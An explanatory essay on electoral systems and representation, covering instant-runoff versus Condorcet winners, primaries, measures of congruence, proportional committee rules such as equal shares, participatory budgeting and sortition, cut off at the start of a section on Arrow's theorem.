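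| How voters behave | Condorcet winner | Instant-runoff winner | Extra distance under instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, ranks all four and knows their positions | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| People rank only nearby candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| People leave rankings incomplete at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| People vote only if a candidate is near them | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
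| People misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Nearby rankings, abstention and misjudgement together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

The first row matches the earlier finding. In the last row the effect nearly disappears, mainly because of incomplete ballots. A centrist wins head-to-head contests because people on either side rank the centrist second, and those second choices are missing if people rank only their favourite. Alaska came fairly close to this. McCune and colleagues calculate that Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only Palin.

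But the gap closes because the Condorcet winners move away from the centre, and the instant-runoff winners also move outwards, from 0.142 to 0.183. So the reanalysis doesn't support the idea that instant-runoff voting reliably elects moderates. It undermines the proposed remedy, a Condorcet rule, because such a rule can't find the centrist from ballots that omit the necessary comparisons. In the same simulations, winners under the Borda count (0.166) and Bucklin voting (0.163) were slightly closer to the median than the Condorcet or instant-runoff winners. Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until somebody has a majority.

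There are still reasons to take the original result seriously. The gap varies by state, and in Alaska it fell only from 36 per cent to 23 per cent. In one set of Michigan simulations, the two rules chose different winners in about 35 per cent of elections, although their winners were on average about equally far from the median. The rate of incomplete ballots also comes from instant-runoff elections and might differ under a Condorcet rule. Voters might rank more candidates if they knew the rule would use every comparison, or candidates might urge supporters to rank nobody else. No American election has used a Condorcet rule in a way that would show how voters and candidates respond, and McCune and colleagues say they would like to see a jurisdiction try one.

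### Primaries and turnout

Both teams chose their candidates at random from the electorate. Real candidates often have to win a party primary first, which can remove a centrist before the general election. Alaska's old system of party primaries could have eliminated Begich, as its new system did in August 2022. Of the Alaskans who ranked a Republican first in that election, 58,973 chose Palin and 53,810 chose Begich. A Republican primary among those voters would have nominated Palin, who would then have lost to Peltola if nobody's preferences had changed.

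Reformers often propose opening primaries to voters outside the party, hoping for more moderate nominees. The example of the townspeople shows why this might achieve little. The fifteen people at 5 would be a minority in either party's primary. If they join the left party's primary, option 2 still wins by 40 to 15, and if they join the other, option 9 wins by 45 to 15.

In *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?* (2014), McGhee, Masket and colleagues compared the voting records of state legislators elected under different primary rules. They found that the openness of a primary had little or no effect on how extreme its winners were.

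Alaska went further in 2020 by replacing party primaries with a single primary open to everyone, from which the top four candidates advance to an instant-runoff election. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries, ranked voting* (2026), supporters credit the system with moderating the state legislature, which bipartisan coalitions have run in recent years. Alaska changed both stages at once, so it is hard to tell how much the primary contributed. Parties have sometimes pressed lower-placed candidates to withdraw before the general election, which avoids splitting the vote but gives voters less choice. Alaskans rejected repeal by a fraction of a percentage point in 2024 and with 53.5 per cent of the vote in 2026.

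Extreme nominees do worse than moderate ones in general elections. In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), the political scientist Andrew Hall studied US House primaries from 1980 to 2010 between a relatively extreme candidate and a more moderate one, estimating their positions from donations. He compared primaries that the extremist barely won with ones the extremist barely lost. Districts in the two groups should be alike on average, so later differences are probably due to the nominee. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's share of the general election vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

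This penalty gives parties a reason to nominate moderates, but when a party nominates an extremist anyway, the seat often goes to the other party rather than to a centrist. Hall found that nominating an extremist moved the district's later voting record in Congress in the opposite direction, so an extreme Republican nominee led on average to more liberal representation.

Turnout matters because an election reflects only the preferences of people who vote. If eleven of the fifteen townspeople at 5 stayed home, the median voter's position would move from 5 to 9, even though nobody had changed their mind. Atkinson and Ganz cite evidence that Americans with the most extreme views are the most likely to vote and donate.

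A candidate might try to win by exciting committed supporters instead of persuading people in the middle. In *Politics Transformed?*, a theoretical comparison of plurality and ranked-choice voting, candidates face this choice under both systems. In the paper's model, ranked-choice voting leads to more polarised platforms than plurality voting does when few voters are engaged and party loyalties are strong.

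In practice, extreme nominees seem to hurt their party on turnout. In *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?* (2018), Hall and Daniel Thompson combined the close-primary method with turnout records for House elections from 2006 to 2014. An extreme nominee reduced their own party's share of the people who turned out and increased the opposing party's share. Much of the electoral penalty for nominating an extremist came from this change in who voted.

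## How closely do elected bodies match the public's spread of views?

A single seat can go to only one position on the line, but a legislature with many seats could in principle include the whole range of public opinion. Political scientists call the match between citizens' views and those of their representatives "congruence". They measure it in several ways, and the same parliament can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

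### Medians, averages and whole distributions

In 2010, Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski classified measures of how closely elected bodies match the public by whether each side is represented as a single position or a full spread of positions. Louwerse and Andeweg review later research in *Measuring representation*.

The simplest measure of this match is the gap between the median citizen's position and the government's. Researchers usually place a coalition government at the average of its parties' positions, weighted by seats. Another measure is the average distance between each citizen and the government. The most demanding measure compares the whole distribution of citizens' positions with that of legislators.

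Even the two simpler measures can rank governments differently. In the town, a government at 2 would be closer to the median citizen than one at 9 (three steps against four), but further from citizens on average (3.6 against 3.4).

Both measures can also miss large differences in spread. Louwerse and Andeweg cite Dutch surveys from 1971 that asked about abortion on a seven-point scale. Voters for the three parties that later formed the Christian Democratic Appeal averaged 3.76, and the parties' members of parliament averaged 3.57. Yet almost 45 per cent of the voters chose one of the two extreme positions, and none of the members did.

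The choice of measure depends partly on what a parliament is for. If its job is to pass the laws a majority wants, the median matters most, at least when political views fall along one dimension. If its job is to give minorities a part in the discussion, the whole distribution matters, although the parliament must still settle on one policy.

### The earth mover's distance

One way to compare two distributions is to measure how much they overlap. Louwerse and Andeweg calculate that Dutch voters and members of parliament overlapped by 88.3 per cent on the left–right scale in 2017. But overlap doesn't measure distance. A council entirely at 6 and one entirely at 0 would both have no overlap with the townspeople, although the council at 6 would be much closer to most of them.

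Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017), in *A New Measure of Congruence*, borrowed a better tool from computer science, the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as earth piled along the line. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. If *fᵢⱼ* is the share of earth that moves from position *xᵢ* to position *xⱼ*, then

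*EMD = minimum of Σ fᵢⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ|*

The shares leaving each position must add up to the share of citizens who hold it, and the shares arriving must add up to the share of legislators who hold it.

Suppose the town elects a council of 20. If all the members are at 5, the 40 per cent of citizens at 2 must move three steps and the 45 per cent at 9 must move four, so the distance is 0.40 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.0. If all the members are at 9, the distance is 0.40 × 7 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.4. Each result equals the citizens' average distance from a single representative at that position, because everyone has to move to the same place. A council with 8, 3 and 9 members at positions 2, 5 and 9 has the same shares as the public, so no one has to move and the distance is 0.

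| Council seats at 2, 5 and 9 | Gap between median citizen and median member | Average citizen's distance from median member | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0, 0, 20 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 9, 0, 11 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.55 |
| 8, 3, 9 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The fourth council, which has no moderates, has a very low earth mover's distance because only 15 per cent of citizens lack a member who shares their position. But its majority would vote for option 9, the last choice of most townspeople. The all-moderate council has a much higher distance, yet it would pass option 5, the Condorcet winner. A low score means that the council contains the public's views in roughly the right proportions, but the public may still dislike its decisions.

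### Proportional and majoritarian systems

Proportional systems aim to give each party a share of seats close to its share of votes, while majoritarian systems, such as plurality voting in single-member districts, favour the largest parties. Whether proportional systems match the public's views more closely depends on which stage of government researchers examine.

G. Bingham Powell reported in 2000 that governments in proportional systems were closer to the median voter. André Blais and Marc André Bodet found no such difference in 2006, and neither did Golder and Stramski. The results may have differed because Powell used experts' judgements of where parties stood, while the others used citizens' perceptions. Powell argued in 2009 that they differed instead because proportional systems had lost their advantage in more recent data. Golder and Lloyd then found in 2014 that the median legislator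 was still closer to the median voter in proportional systems, but the government was not.

Golder and Stramski found that elected bodies match the public's whole distribution of views more closely in more proportional systems. Louwerse and Andeweg note that Lupu and colleagues reached a different result using the earth mover's distance, so this advantage is open to dispute. Louwerse and Andeweg conclude that proportional systems seem to produce a somewhat better match in the legislature but no better match in government.

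The town's perfectly proportional council shows how the advantage can disappear. No group has the 11 seats needed for a majority, so two of them must form a coalition. If the members at 2 and 5 govern together, their weighted average position is (8 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 11, or about 2.8. If the members at 5 and 9 govern together, the average is 8. Both averages are at least two steps from the median citizen, although the council's earth mover's distance is 0. A coalition might let its most moderate members decide, so the weighted average is a rough guide to what it would do.

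Some researchers infer the median voter's position from the parties people vote for, which assumes that everybody votes for the party closest to their views. Paul Warwick found large differences between medians calculated this way and medians based on voters' own descriptions of where they stand. Powell accepts that this method usually makes congruence look better than it is, but argues that the two methods still rank countries similarly.

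A single left–right line can also hide disagreements on other issues. Louwerse and Andeweg cite figures on 215 governments in 11 countries. In 56.7 per cent of these cases, the median legislators on the main and second dimensions of politics belonged to different parties.

### Leapfrog representation in the United States

Americans elect members of Congress one at a time, so the forces that favour candidates away from the middle can operate in every district. In *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, Bafumi and Herron (2010) placed voters and legislators on a shared scale by combining legislators' votes with a 2006 survey that asked people for their views on bills Congress had voted on.

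Few voters who shared a party with their House member were more extreme than that member. In the Congress elected in 2004, 4.1 per cent of Democratic voters were further left than their Democratic member, and 8.7 per cent of Republican voters were further right than their Republican member. The figures for the next Congress were 5.5 and 7.3 per cent.

When a seat changed parties, one relative extremist replaced another from the opposite side. Bafumi and Herron call this leapfrog representation, because the seat jumps over the moderates in between. In Virginia in 2006, the Democrat Jim Webb defeated the Republican senator George Allen. On a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, the estimated position of the senator in that seat moved from 1.66 to −0.94. The median House member also leapfrogged the median American voter in that year's election, moving from the voter's right to the voter's left.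 The Senate's median moved less.

Senators were also extreme compared with their states' voters, and state borders aren't redrawn, so politicians' control over district boundaries cannot be the whole explanation. Donors may be part of it. Among Republican voters with a Republican House member in the first of the two Congresses, donors were on average 0.82 units from their member, compared with 0.98 for non-donors. The gap was similar among Democrats.

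Each survey respondent answered only a limited number of questions, and Bafumi and Herron are much more confident about the medians than about individual voters' positions. The finding that representatives leapfrog the median voter is therefore more reliable than the exact share of voters found to be more extreme than their representatives.

### Moderate on average, extreme on the issues

Broockman (2015) raises a more serious objection in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, arguing that this kind of score measures how consistently someone takes one side, not how extreme their opinions are.

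Suppose a district has five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, in different combinations, so that each issue has a liberal majority of three to two. A representative who follows the majority on every issue will cast five liberal votes and be further left on an ideological scale than any voter in the district. To look as moderate as the voters, the representative would have to vote against the majority twice.

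Averaging can also hide extreme opinions. Someone who chooses the most liberal policy on taxes and the most conservative policy on immigration gets the same score as someone who chooses a compromise on both.

Broockman tested how common this was by asking people to choose one of seven policies on each of twelve issues. Positions 3 and 5 were the typical Democratic and Republican ones, 4 was a moderate policy between them, and 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than either party's. On the typical issue, about 45 per cent of the public chose a policy beyond the parties' positions, and 18 per cent chose the moderate one, the same share as in a sample of state legislators. People near the middle of a standard ideological scale were no more likely to choose moderate policies than people near its ends.

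Researchers who use these scales reply that answers to single survey questions are full of errors and averaging removes them. If so, someone's answer to a question should predict their later answer to the same question only about as well as it predicts their answers to others. Broockman surveyed 515 people twice and found an average correlation of 0.56 between their two answers on the same issue, compared with 0.13 between answers on different issues. People seem to have lasting opinions that their overall ideology does not predict. Douglas Ahler and Broockman found that these opinions also help predict people's later choices, so they are not just survey errors.

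The legislators in Broockman's survey were state politicians who responded, not members of Congress, and the results depend on which policies the researchers chose to offer. Broockman thinks it is too early to overturn the conventional view on this evidence. But the evidence weakens the claim that voters want moderate policies and only politicians want extreme ones.

Leapfrogging can be a problem even if Broockman is right. A voter who is liberal on health care and conservative on immigration agrees with a consistently liberal representative only on health care and with a consistently conservative one only on immigration, so changing the party in power changes which of the voter's preferences is left out.

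A parliament can match the public perfectly on each issue and still represent nobody well. Suppose half the citizens want 10 on parks and 0 on roads, and the other half want the reverse. In their parliament, half the members want 10 on both and half want 0 on both. The earth mover's distance is 0 on each issue, yet no member shares any citizen's combination of views. Researchers can also apply the measure to several issues at once. If they count steps on both issues together, the distance here is 10.

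### Whose views do legislators share?

A legislature's views may also be closer to those of some groups of citizens than to those of others. Lupu and Warner (2022), in *Affluence and Congruence*, gathered every publicly available academic survey of national legislators and matched the answers with surveys of the public. Their data include 92,000 observations of legislators and 3.9 million of citizens, from 52 countries over 33 years. Most of the data come from Europe and Latin America. The United States is missing because no suitable survey of Congress was publicly available.

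Lupu and Warner divided each country's citizens into five groups by wealth, or by income or occupation where they had no data on wealth. On a left–right scale from −1 to 1, the average earth mover's distance between legislators and the richest fifth was 0.18. For less affluent citizens it was about 0.03, or 16 per cent, greater. In the quarter of cases where rich and poor disagreed most, the poorest fifth were 31 per cent further from legislators than the richest. They found no clear difference between the richest and middle fifths in their distance from legislators.

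Whether legislators' views were closer to those of richer or poorer citizens depended on the issue. In Latin America, the richest fifth were about 7 per cent closer than the poorest to legislators' views on the state's role in the economy. On same-sex marriage, the poorest were 37 per cent closer than the richest. Surveys from Sweden and 17 African countries showed a similar pattern, with richer or higher-status citizens closer to legislators on economic questions and poorer or working-class citizens closer on cultural ones.

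These legislators may not have been following either group. In most of the Latin American countries, they wanted even less state intervention in the economy than the richest fifth did. Lupu and Warner suggest that business groups could be pushing politicians to the right on economics while churches do the same on culture. In that case, it would be a coincidence that the economic position suits the rich and the cultural one suits the poor.

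The richest fifth of a country is a much broader group than the people who run its largest companies. REDIRECT's *Whom do representatives serve* (2026) presents a study by Paolo Marzi and Michele Scotto di Vettimo, who compared party representatives in 16 European countries with their own voters and with economic elites, defined as owners and top managers of big firms and leaders of business associations. All three groups answered the same questions in surveys in 2007, 2016 and 2017.

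On a scale from 0 to 1, representatives were on average 0.134 away from their voters and 0.124 away from economic elites, which put them about 8 per cent further from their voters. The gap was much larger on cultural values, where representatives were 51 per cent further from their voters than from the elites. On economic policy, they were closer to their voters than to the elites.

This reverses the pattern that Lupu and Warner found, but Marzi and Scotto di Vettimo compared each party with its own supporters, who have already chosen it partly for its economic policies. The business leaders were also further to the right on economics than most citizens and politicians. The scores for individual parties are rough because some had only three representatives in the survey. The average bias towards elites shrank after the Eurozone crisis, mainly because representatives and their voters moved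 closer together on European integration.

### Does policy follow the rich?

Legislators can share the views of the rich without acting on them, so other researchers look at which policies governments adopt. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy with the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups. After they allowed for the other two groups, the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on outcomes. They concluded that "America's claims to being a democratic society are seriously threatened".

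Peter Enns objected in 2015 that people with different incomes usually want much the same things, so a government that listened only to the rich would still often do what middle-income people wanted. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same policy proposals. They found that majorities of middle-income and rich people disagreed on only 185 of them, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those.

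Gilens replied to Enns that "democracy by coincidence" is not enough. People who get a policy only because richer people also want it have no influence of their own, and they will lose it if the rich change their minds. Both claims can be true of the same government, since Enns's is about how often people get the policies they want and Gilens's is about whether their wanting a policy makes any difference.

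Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, distinguishes responsiveness from congruence more formally. Responsiveness is how much a politician's or government's actions change as public support changes, while congruence is how closely those actions match what the public wants. For example, if the minimum wage is $11 and citizens who used to want $10 now want $11, a government that responds by raising the wage to $12 has moved as far as the public has, but its policy no longer matches what the public wants.

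Matsusaka compared responsiveness with congruence in practice using 33 laws from ten US states that opponents had forced to a referendum, so voters and legislators decided on the same text. Responsiveness was an unreliable guide to congruence, and sometimes made the less representative group of legislators look more representative. We therefore can't use an estimate of whose opinions move policy, such as Gilens and Page's, to determine how often each group gets what it wants.

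In the same data, 66 per cent of the 4,192 votes cast by legislators agreed with the majority in their own district. Voting at random would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. Laws that provoke a referendum are more controversial than most, so legislators may agree with their districts more or less often on the many bills that nobody challenges.

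## Can several winners or a random draw reproduce the spread?

A council with eight members at 2, three at 5 and nine at 9 would match the hundred townspeople exactly, but the town needs a way to choose it. Giving each party seats in proportion to its votes works well when every voter supports one party. Proportionality is harder to define when people like candidates from several parties, or vote on projects unconnected to parties. Voting theorists have set out precise requirements for these cases, and in 2026 they settled the main open question about them. The alternative is to draw ballots or people at random.

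### What a group of voters is owed

Much of this research uses approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If *n* voters elect *k* members, each seat corresponds to *n*/*k* voters. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, used this figure to define two requirements:

- Justified representation: if at least *n*/*k* voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve a winner.
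- Extended justified representation: if at least *ℓ* × *n*/*k* voters all approve the same *ℓ* candidates, at least one of those voters must approve *ℓ* winners.

Suppose the town elects a council of ten, so each seat corresponds to ten voters. At least ten candidates stand at each of the three positions, and people approve all the candidates at their own position and no others. Each candidate at 9 then gets 45 approvals, each at 2 gets 40 and each at 5 gets 15. If the ten candidates with the most approvals win, all ten come from position 9. This violates justified representation, because the 40 people at 2 and the 15 at 5 are each a large enough group for a seat but get none. Extended justified representation would guarantee four seats to position 2, four to position 9 and one to position 5, and leave the tenth seat open.

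Aziz and colleagues considered promising a representative to every member of a group, rather than to only one, but found elections in which no committee could keep that promise.

Proportional approval voting satisfies both requirements. The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed it in 1895, when Swedish conservatives wanted proportional elections because they expected to become a minority under the coming universal suffrage. Each voter gives a committee one point for the first member they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins. The table shows how many points each extra member from a position would add in the town.

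| Position | First member | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (40 voters) | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 (15 voters) | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 9 (45 voters) | 45 | 22.5 | 15 | 11.3 | 9 |

The ten largest numbers give four seats to position 2, one to position 5 and five to position 9.

The rule never leaves out a group that deserves a seat. If a voter approves of three winners, removing any one of them loses a third of a point, so that voter's possible losses add up to one point. Voters with no approved winner have nothing to lose. If there are *n*/*k* such voters, everyone's possible losses add up to less than *n*, so there is at least one winner whose removal would lose less than *n*/*k* points. Replacing that winner with a candidate whom the excluded group approves would add at least *n*/*k* points, so the original committee can't have had the highest score.

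Aziz and colleagues also prove that no other set of weights guarantees extended justified representation. If later winners count for more than these fractions, large groups can take seats from small ones, and if they count for less, large groups can get too few seats. But finding the best committee is computationally hard when ballots overlap. Sweden briefly used a shortcut that fills one seat at a time, but it can violate even basic justified representation.

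The method of equal shares is easier to compute. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced it as Rule X. Every voter gets one unit of imaginary money, and a seat costs *n*/*k* units, which is ten in the town. Only a candidate's supporters can pay for that candidate. At each step, the method elects the candidate whose supporters can cover the cost with the smallest equal payment, except that anyone with less than that amount pays whatever they have left.

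The people at 9 can elect a candidate for 0.22 units each, the lowest price available. They elect four and have five units left between them. The people at 2 then elect four candidates at 0.25 each and run out of money. The people at 5 elect one candidate at 0.67 each and also have five units left. Nine seats are now filled, and the two groups with money left support no candidate in common. One way to finish is to repeat the count with slightly larger budgets until a group can afford the last seat. The people at 9 can do so once everyone has 1.11 units, which produces the same council as proportional approval voting.

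Proportional approval voting and equal shares can disagree when ballots overlap. In an example from Peters and Skowron, six voters elect twelve members. Three voters approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate of their own. The other three voters each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. Proportional approval voting gives every voter three approved winners. Equal shares gives four to each of the voters who agree and two to each of the others, because voters who agree can split the cost of a seat. Added up across voters, the number of approved winners is 18 under both rules. Proportional approval voting favours equal satisfaction, while equal shares gives people equal power to choose members, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

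### A city budget in Poland

Equal shares can also handle winners that cost different amounts, so it suits participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects their city will fund. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) reports that the vast majority of these cities use a greedy rule, which funds projects in order, starting with the one that has the most votes, until the money runs out.

In April 2023 the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use equal shares, allocating a budget of one million złoty (about €220,000). The 6,586 voters could approve as many of the 64 environmental projects as they liked. Splitting the budget equally gave each voter about 151 złoty, but this left money unspent, so everyone's share was raised to 313. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares the result with what the greedy rule would have funded from the same ballots.

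| | Equal shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Projects that only this rule funds | 11 | 4 |
| Total votes for those projects | 2,414 | 1,453 |
| Voters who get none of their choices | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of choices each voter gets | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Furthest any resident lives from a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The greedy rule would have favoured several of the most expensive projects and left the southern part of the municipality with nothing. Under equal shares, some popular proposals lost because their supporters had already spent their money on other projects. For example, a nature trail in the village of Pawlikowice cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left after helping to pay for six projects with more votes.

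Some of the method's designers worked on this comparison, and residents might have voted differently under the greedy rule. But evidence from other cities is similar. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) applied both rules to 35 of that city's budget votes and found that equal shares was fairer on every measure tested, with a small loss in total satisfaction. Some loss is likely if satisfaction depends on the money spent on projects a voter supports, because the greedy rule comes close to maximising that total. The Swiss city of Aarau funded 17 projects with equal shares, ten more than the greedy rule would have chosen. However, *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that equal shares is likely to drop some of a city's four most popular projects, which may be hard to explain to the people who voted for them.

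### Committees that no group would leave

Extended justified representation protects only groups whose members agree on enough candidates. The core, a stricter test from game theory, has no such condition. Any group of voters may propose a smaller committee that fills its proportional share of the seats. In the town, for instance, any thirty people could propose three members. A committee is in the core if no group can propose an alternative that gives everyone in the group more winners they approve of than the original committee does.

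Proportional approval voting fails this test in the six-voter example. The three voters who agree are half the electorate, so they may propose six members. Electing the six candidates they approve between them would give each of them four approved winners instead of three. Peters and Skowron show that any rule has this problem if it chooses committees based only on how many approved winners each voter gets.

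For about ten years, nobody knew whether every approval election had a committee in the core. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that one exists if there are at most eight seats or at most fifteen candidates. In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots, in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026). In September, they proved that the core is never empty, in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and the voting rule it depends on, in a long session with them. The theorem has also been verified in the proof checker Lean.

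The proof again gives each voter one unit of money, which the voter divides between approved winners and a reserve. The division must meet three conditions:

- Each voter's reserve is at least as large as that voter's biggest payment.
- No winner receives more than *n*/*k* in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than *n*/*k* in reserve between them.

If such a division exists, no group can break away. Suppose every member of a group prefers another committee. Members pledge to each candidate they approve on it what they already pay if the candidate is a current winner, and their whole reserve if not. Each member approves more people on the new committee than on the old one, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment it replaces, so each member pledges at least one unit in total. But no candidate can receive more than *n*/*k* in pledges, and those who aren't current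 winners receive less. The group therefore has too few voters to claim all the seats on its proposed committee.

In the six-voter example, *n*/*k* is one half. Under the committee that gives everyone three winners, an even division would have each voter pay a quarter to each winner and keep a quarter. The three shared favourites would receive three-quarters each, more than the limit of one half. The other committee has a valid division. The voters who agree pay a sixth to each shared favourite and a quarter to their own extra candidate, and keep a quarter, while everyone else pays a third to each of two winners and keeps a third. The new rule selects the committee that allows the most even payments without overpaying any winner. A computer can efficiently find a committee in the core by swapping one member at a time.

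The theorem assumes that every seat costs the same and that voters care only about how many of their approved candidates win. It doesn't cover city budgets, where projects have different costs, and the method the three researchers used in May doesn't work for such budgets. An election can also have many committees in the core, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Drawing a ballot or a panel by lot

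In the town, drawing one ballot at random gives each option a chance equal to its share of first choices (40, 15 and 45 per cent). Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, this is the only rule that treats all voters alike, never rewards lying and never picks an option when everyone prefers a particular alternative. But Gibbard thought it left too much to chance. Chance would matter less over many draws. If a hundred such towns each drew a ballot to fill a seat in a national parliament, position 2 would usually get between 30 and 50 seats.

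Sortition draws people at random instead of ballots, and those chosen discuss an issue before they decide. Athens used it in the fifth century BC. Modern citizens' assemblies have helped bring about changes such as the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland. If everyone is equally likely to serve, each group's share of the panel equals, on average, its share of the population, even if the organisers never thought of it as a group.

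A single panel can still differ noticeably from the average. If the town drew twenty people, there would be a 22 per cent chance that more than half came from position 9. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report that the median panel in an international database has 40 members. If 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, support on a panel of that size could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent.

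Most people also decline to take part. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), only 2 to 5 per cent are typically willing to serve. Organisers usually invite thousands of people and draw the panel from those who accept. Some groups, including graduates, are more likely to accept, so organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. To meet the quotas, they have to give volunteers from scarce groups a better chance of selection than others.

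Older selection algorithms added people one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later, but they didn't control each person's overall chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) developed an alternative called LEXIMIN in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. It builds a list of panels that meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the volunteer with the next-lowest chance, and so on, before drawing one panel using those probabilities.

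The researchers tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, a widely used older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. One assembly needed 110 people from a pool of 1,727, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 per cent. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03 per cent under the older algorithm, compared with 2.6 per cent under LEXIMIN. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older algorithm than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

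LEXIMIN makes the draw fairer to volunteers but does nothing for people who never volunteered. The 2020 paper proposes a correction that gives someone half as likely to accept an invitation roughly twice the chance of selection once in the pool. This depends on good estimates of how likely people are to accept. Spada and Peixoto point out that people may refuse because they dislike public meetings or feel ignored in politics, and quotas for age or education can't restore the opinions that go with those feelings. A larger panel wouldn't help if the same kinds of people stayed away.

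A panel that changes its mind during discussion also stops reflecting what the public currently thinks. Supporters reply that the aim is to find out what people would think after learning more. Spada and Peixoto answer that this would take several independent panels, because the personalities in any one group might sway its conclusions.

### When the winners have to decide

If a proportional council or panel decides everything by majority vote, a group with 40 per cent of the seats can take part in the debates and still lose every vote.

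Power-sharing rules are meant to prevent this by extending proportionality to the government or by giving minorities a veto. Northern Ireland gives parties most ministries in proportion to their seats, and requires support from both unionists and nationalists for some votes. But its government stopped functioning for three years from 2017 and for two years from 2022, each time after a large party withdrew. Another approach is to set a high voting threshold, and guides to citizens' assemblies often recommend around 80 per cent for final decisions. Both approaches make it harder to ignore a minority, but they also let a minority preserve a policy that most people want to change.

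Bargaining can produce a fairer result without a veto. Members who care mainly about parks can support a new library in exchange for votes on parks. But a bloc with eleven of the twenty council seats doesn't need anyone else's votes, so it has little reason to trade.

The voting rule can also discourage compromise before the council meets. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén made this objection to Thiele's rule in 1899. Peters and Skowron adapt his example, in which there are five seats, 3,000 voters support one party, 1,000 support another, and everyone approves one independent candidate. Under proportional approval voting, the independent and four members of the larger party score 7,850 points, while replacing one of those four with a member of the smaller party gives 7,750. The smaller party gets no seat of its own because the independent counts as its representative. If its voters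 had refused to approve the independent, they would have won a seat, and the other four would have gone to candidates the larger party's voters approve, possibly including the independent. Equal shares removes this penalty. All 4,000 voters split the cost of the independent, and the larger party's voters have enough money left for three seats and the smaller party's for one.

A group that makes many decisions can divide them in proportion to its members' preferences. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week. If they are split five to three between pizza and curry, a proportional rule chooses pizza in five of every eight weeks and curry in the other three, while majority voting chooses pizza every week.

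*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) extends this to groups that agree only some of the time. If 40 per cent of voters agree on half of the decisions, they should approve of at least 20 per cent of all the outcomes. One rule in the paper is based on a method of Phragmén's, in which voters earn imaginary money at a steady rate and spend it when they get their way. Voters who keep losing save up until they can win. This rule needs no information about future decisions, whereas proportional approval voting has to consider all the decisions at once. When a group can plan everything together, such as a week of activities, stronger guarantees are possible, and *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) shows how to meet them efficiently.

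Taking turns is the best of these replies for a permanent minority, because it doesn't require the minority to have a veto or the majority to need its votes. But it works only when decisions are separate, recur often enough and are similar in importance. It can't divide a single decision, such as whether a town builds a bridge. And a minority that gets its way on four votes out of ten has gained little if it cares about the other six, which an approval ballot doesn't record.

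## How much is lost when a ballot leaves out strength of preference?

A ranked ballot doesn't record strength of preference. A voter who slightly prefers a pool to a library can cancel out the vote of someone who badly needs the library. Two well-known theorems describe faults that no method of counting rankings can avoid. More recent research measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose by relying on rankings. Some voting systems try to recover the missing information by giving people a limited number of votes to put toward what they care about most.

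### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine the rankings of two or more people into one collective ranking. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, it comes higher in the collective ranking.
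- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
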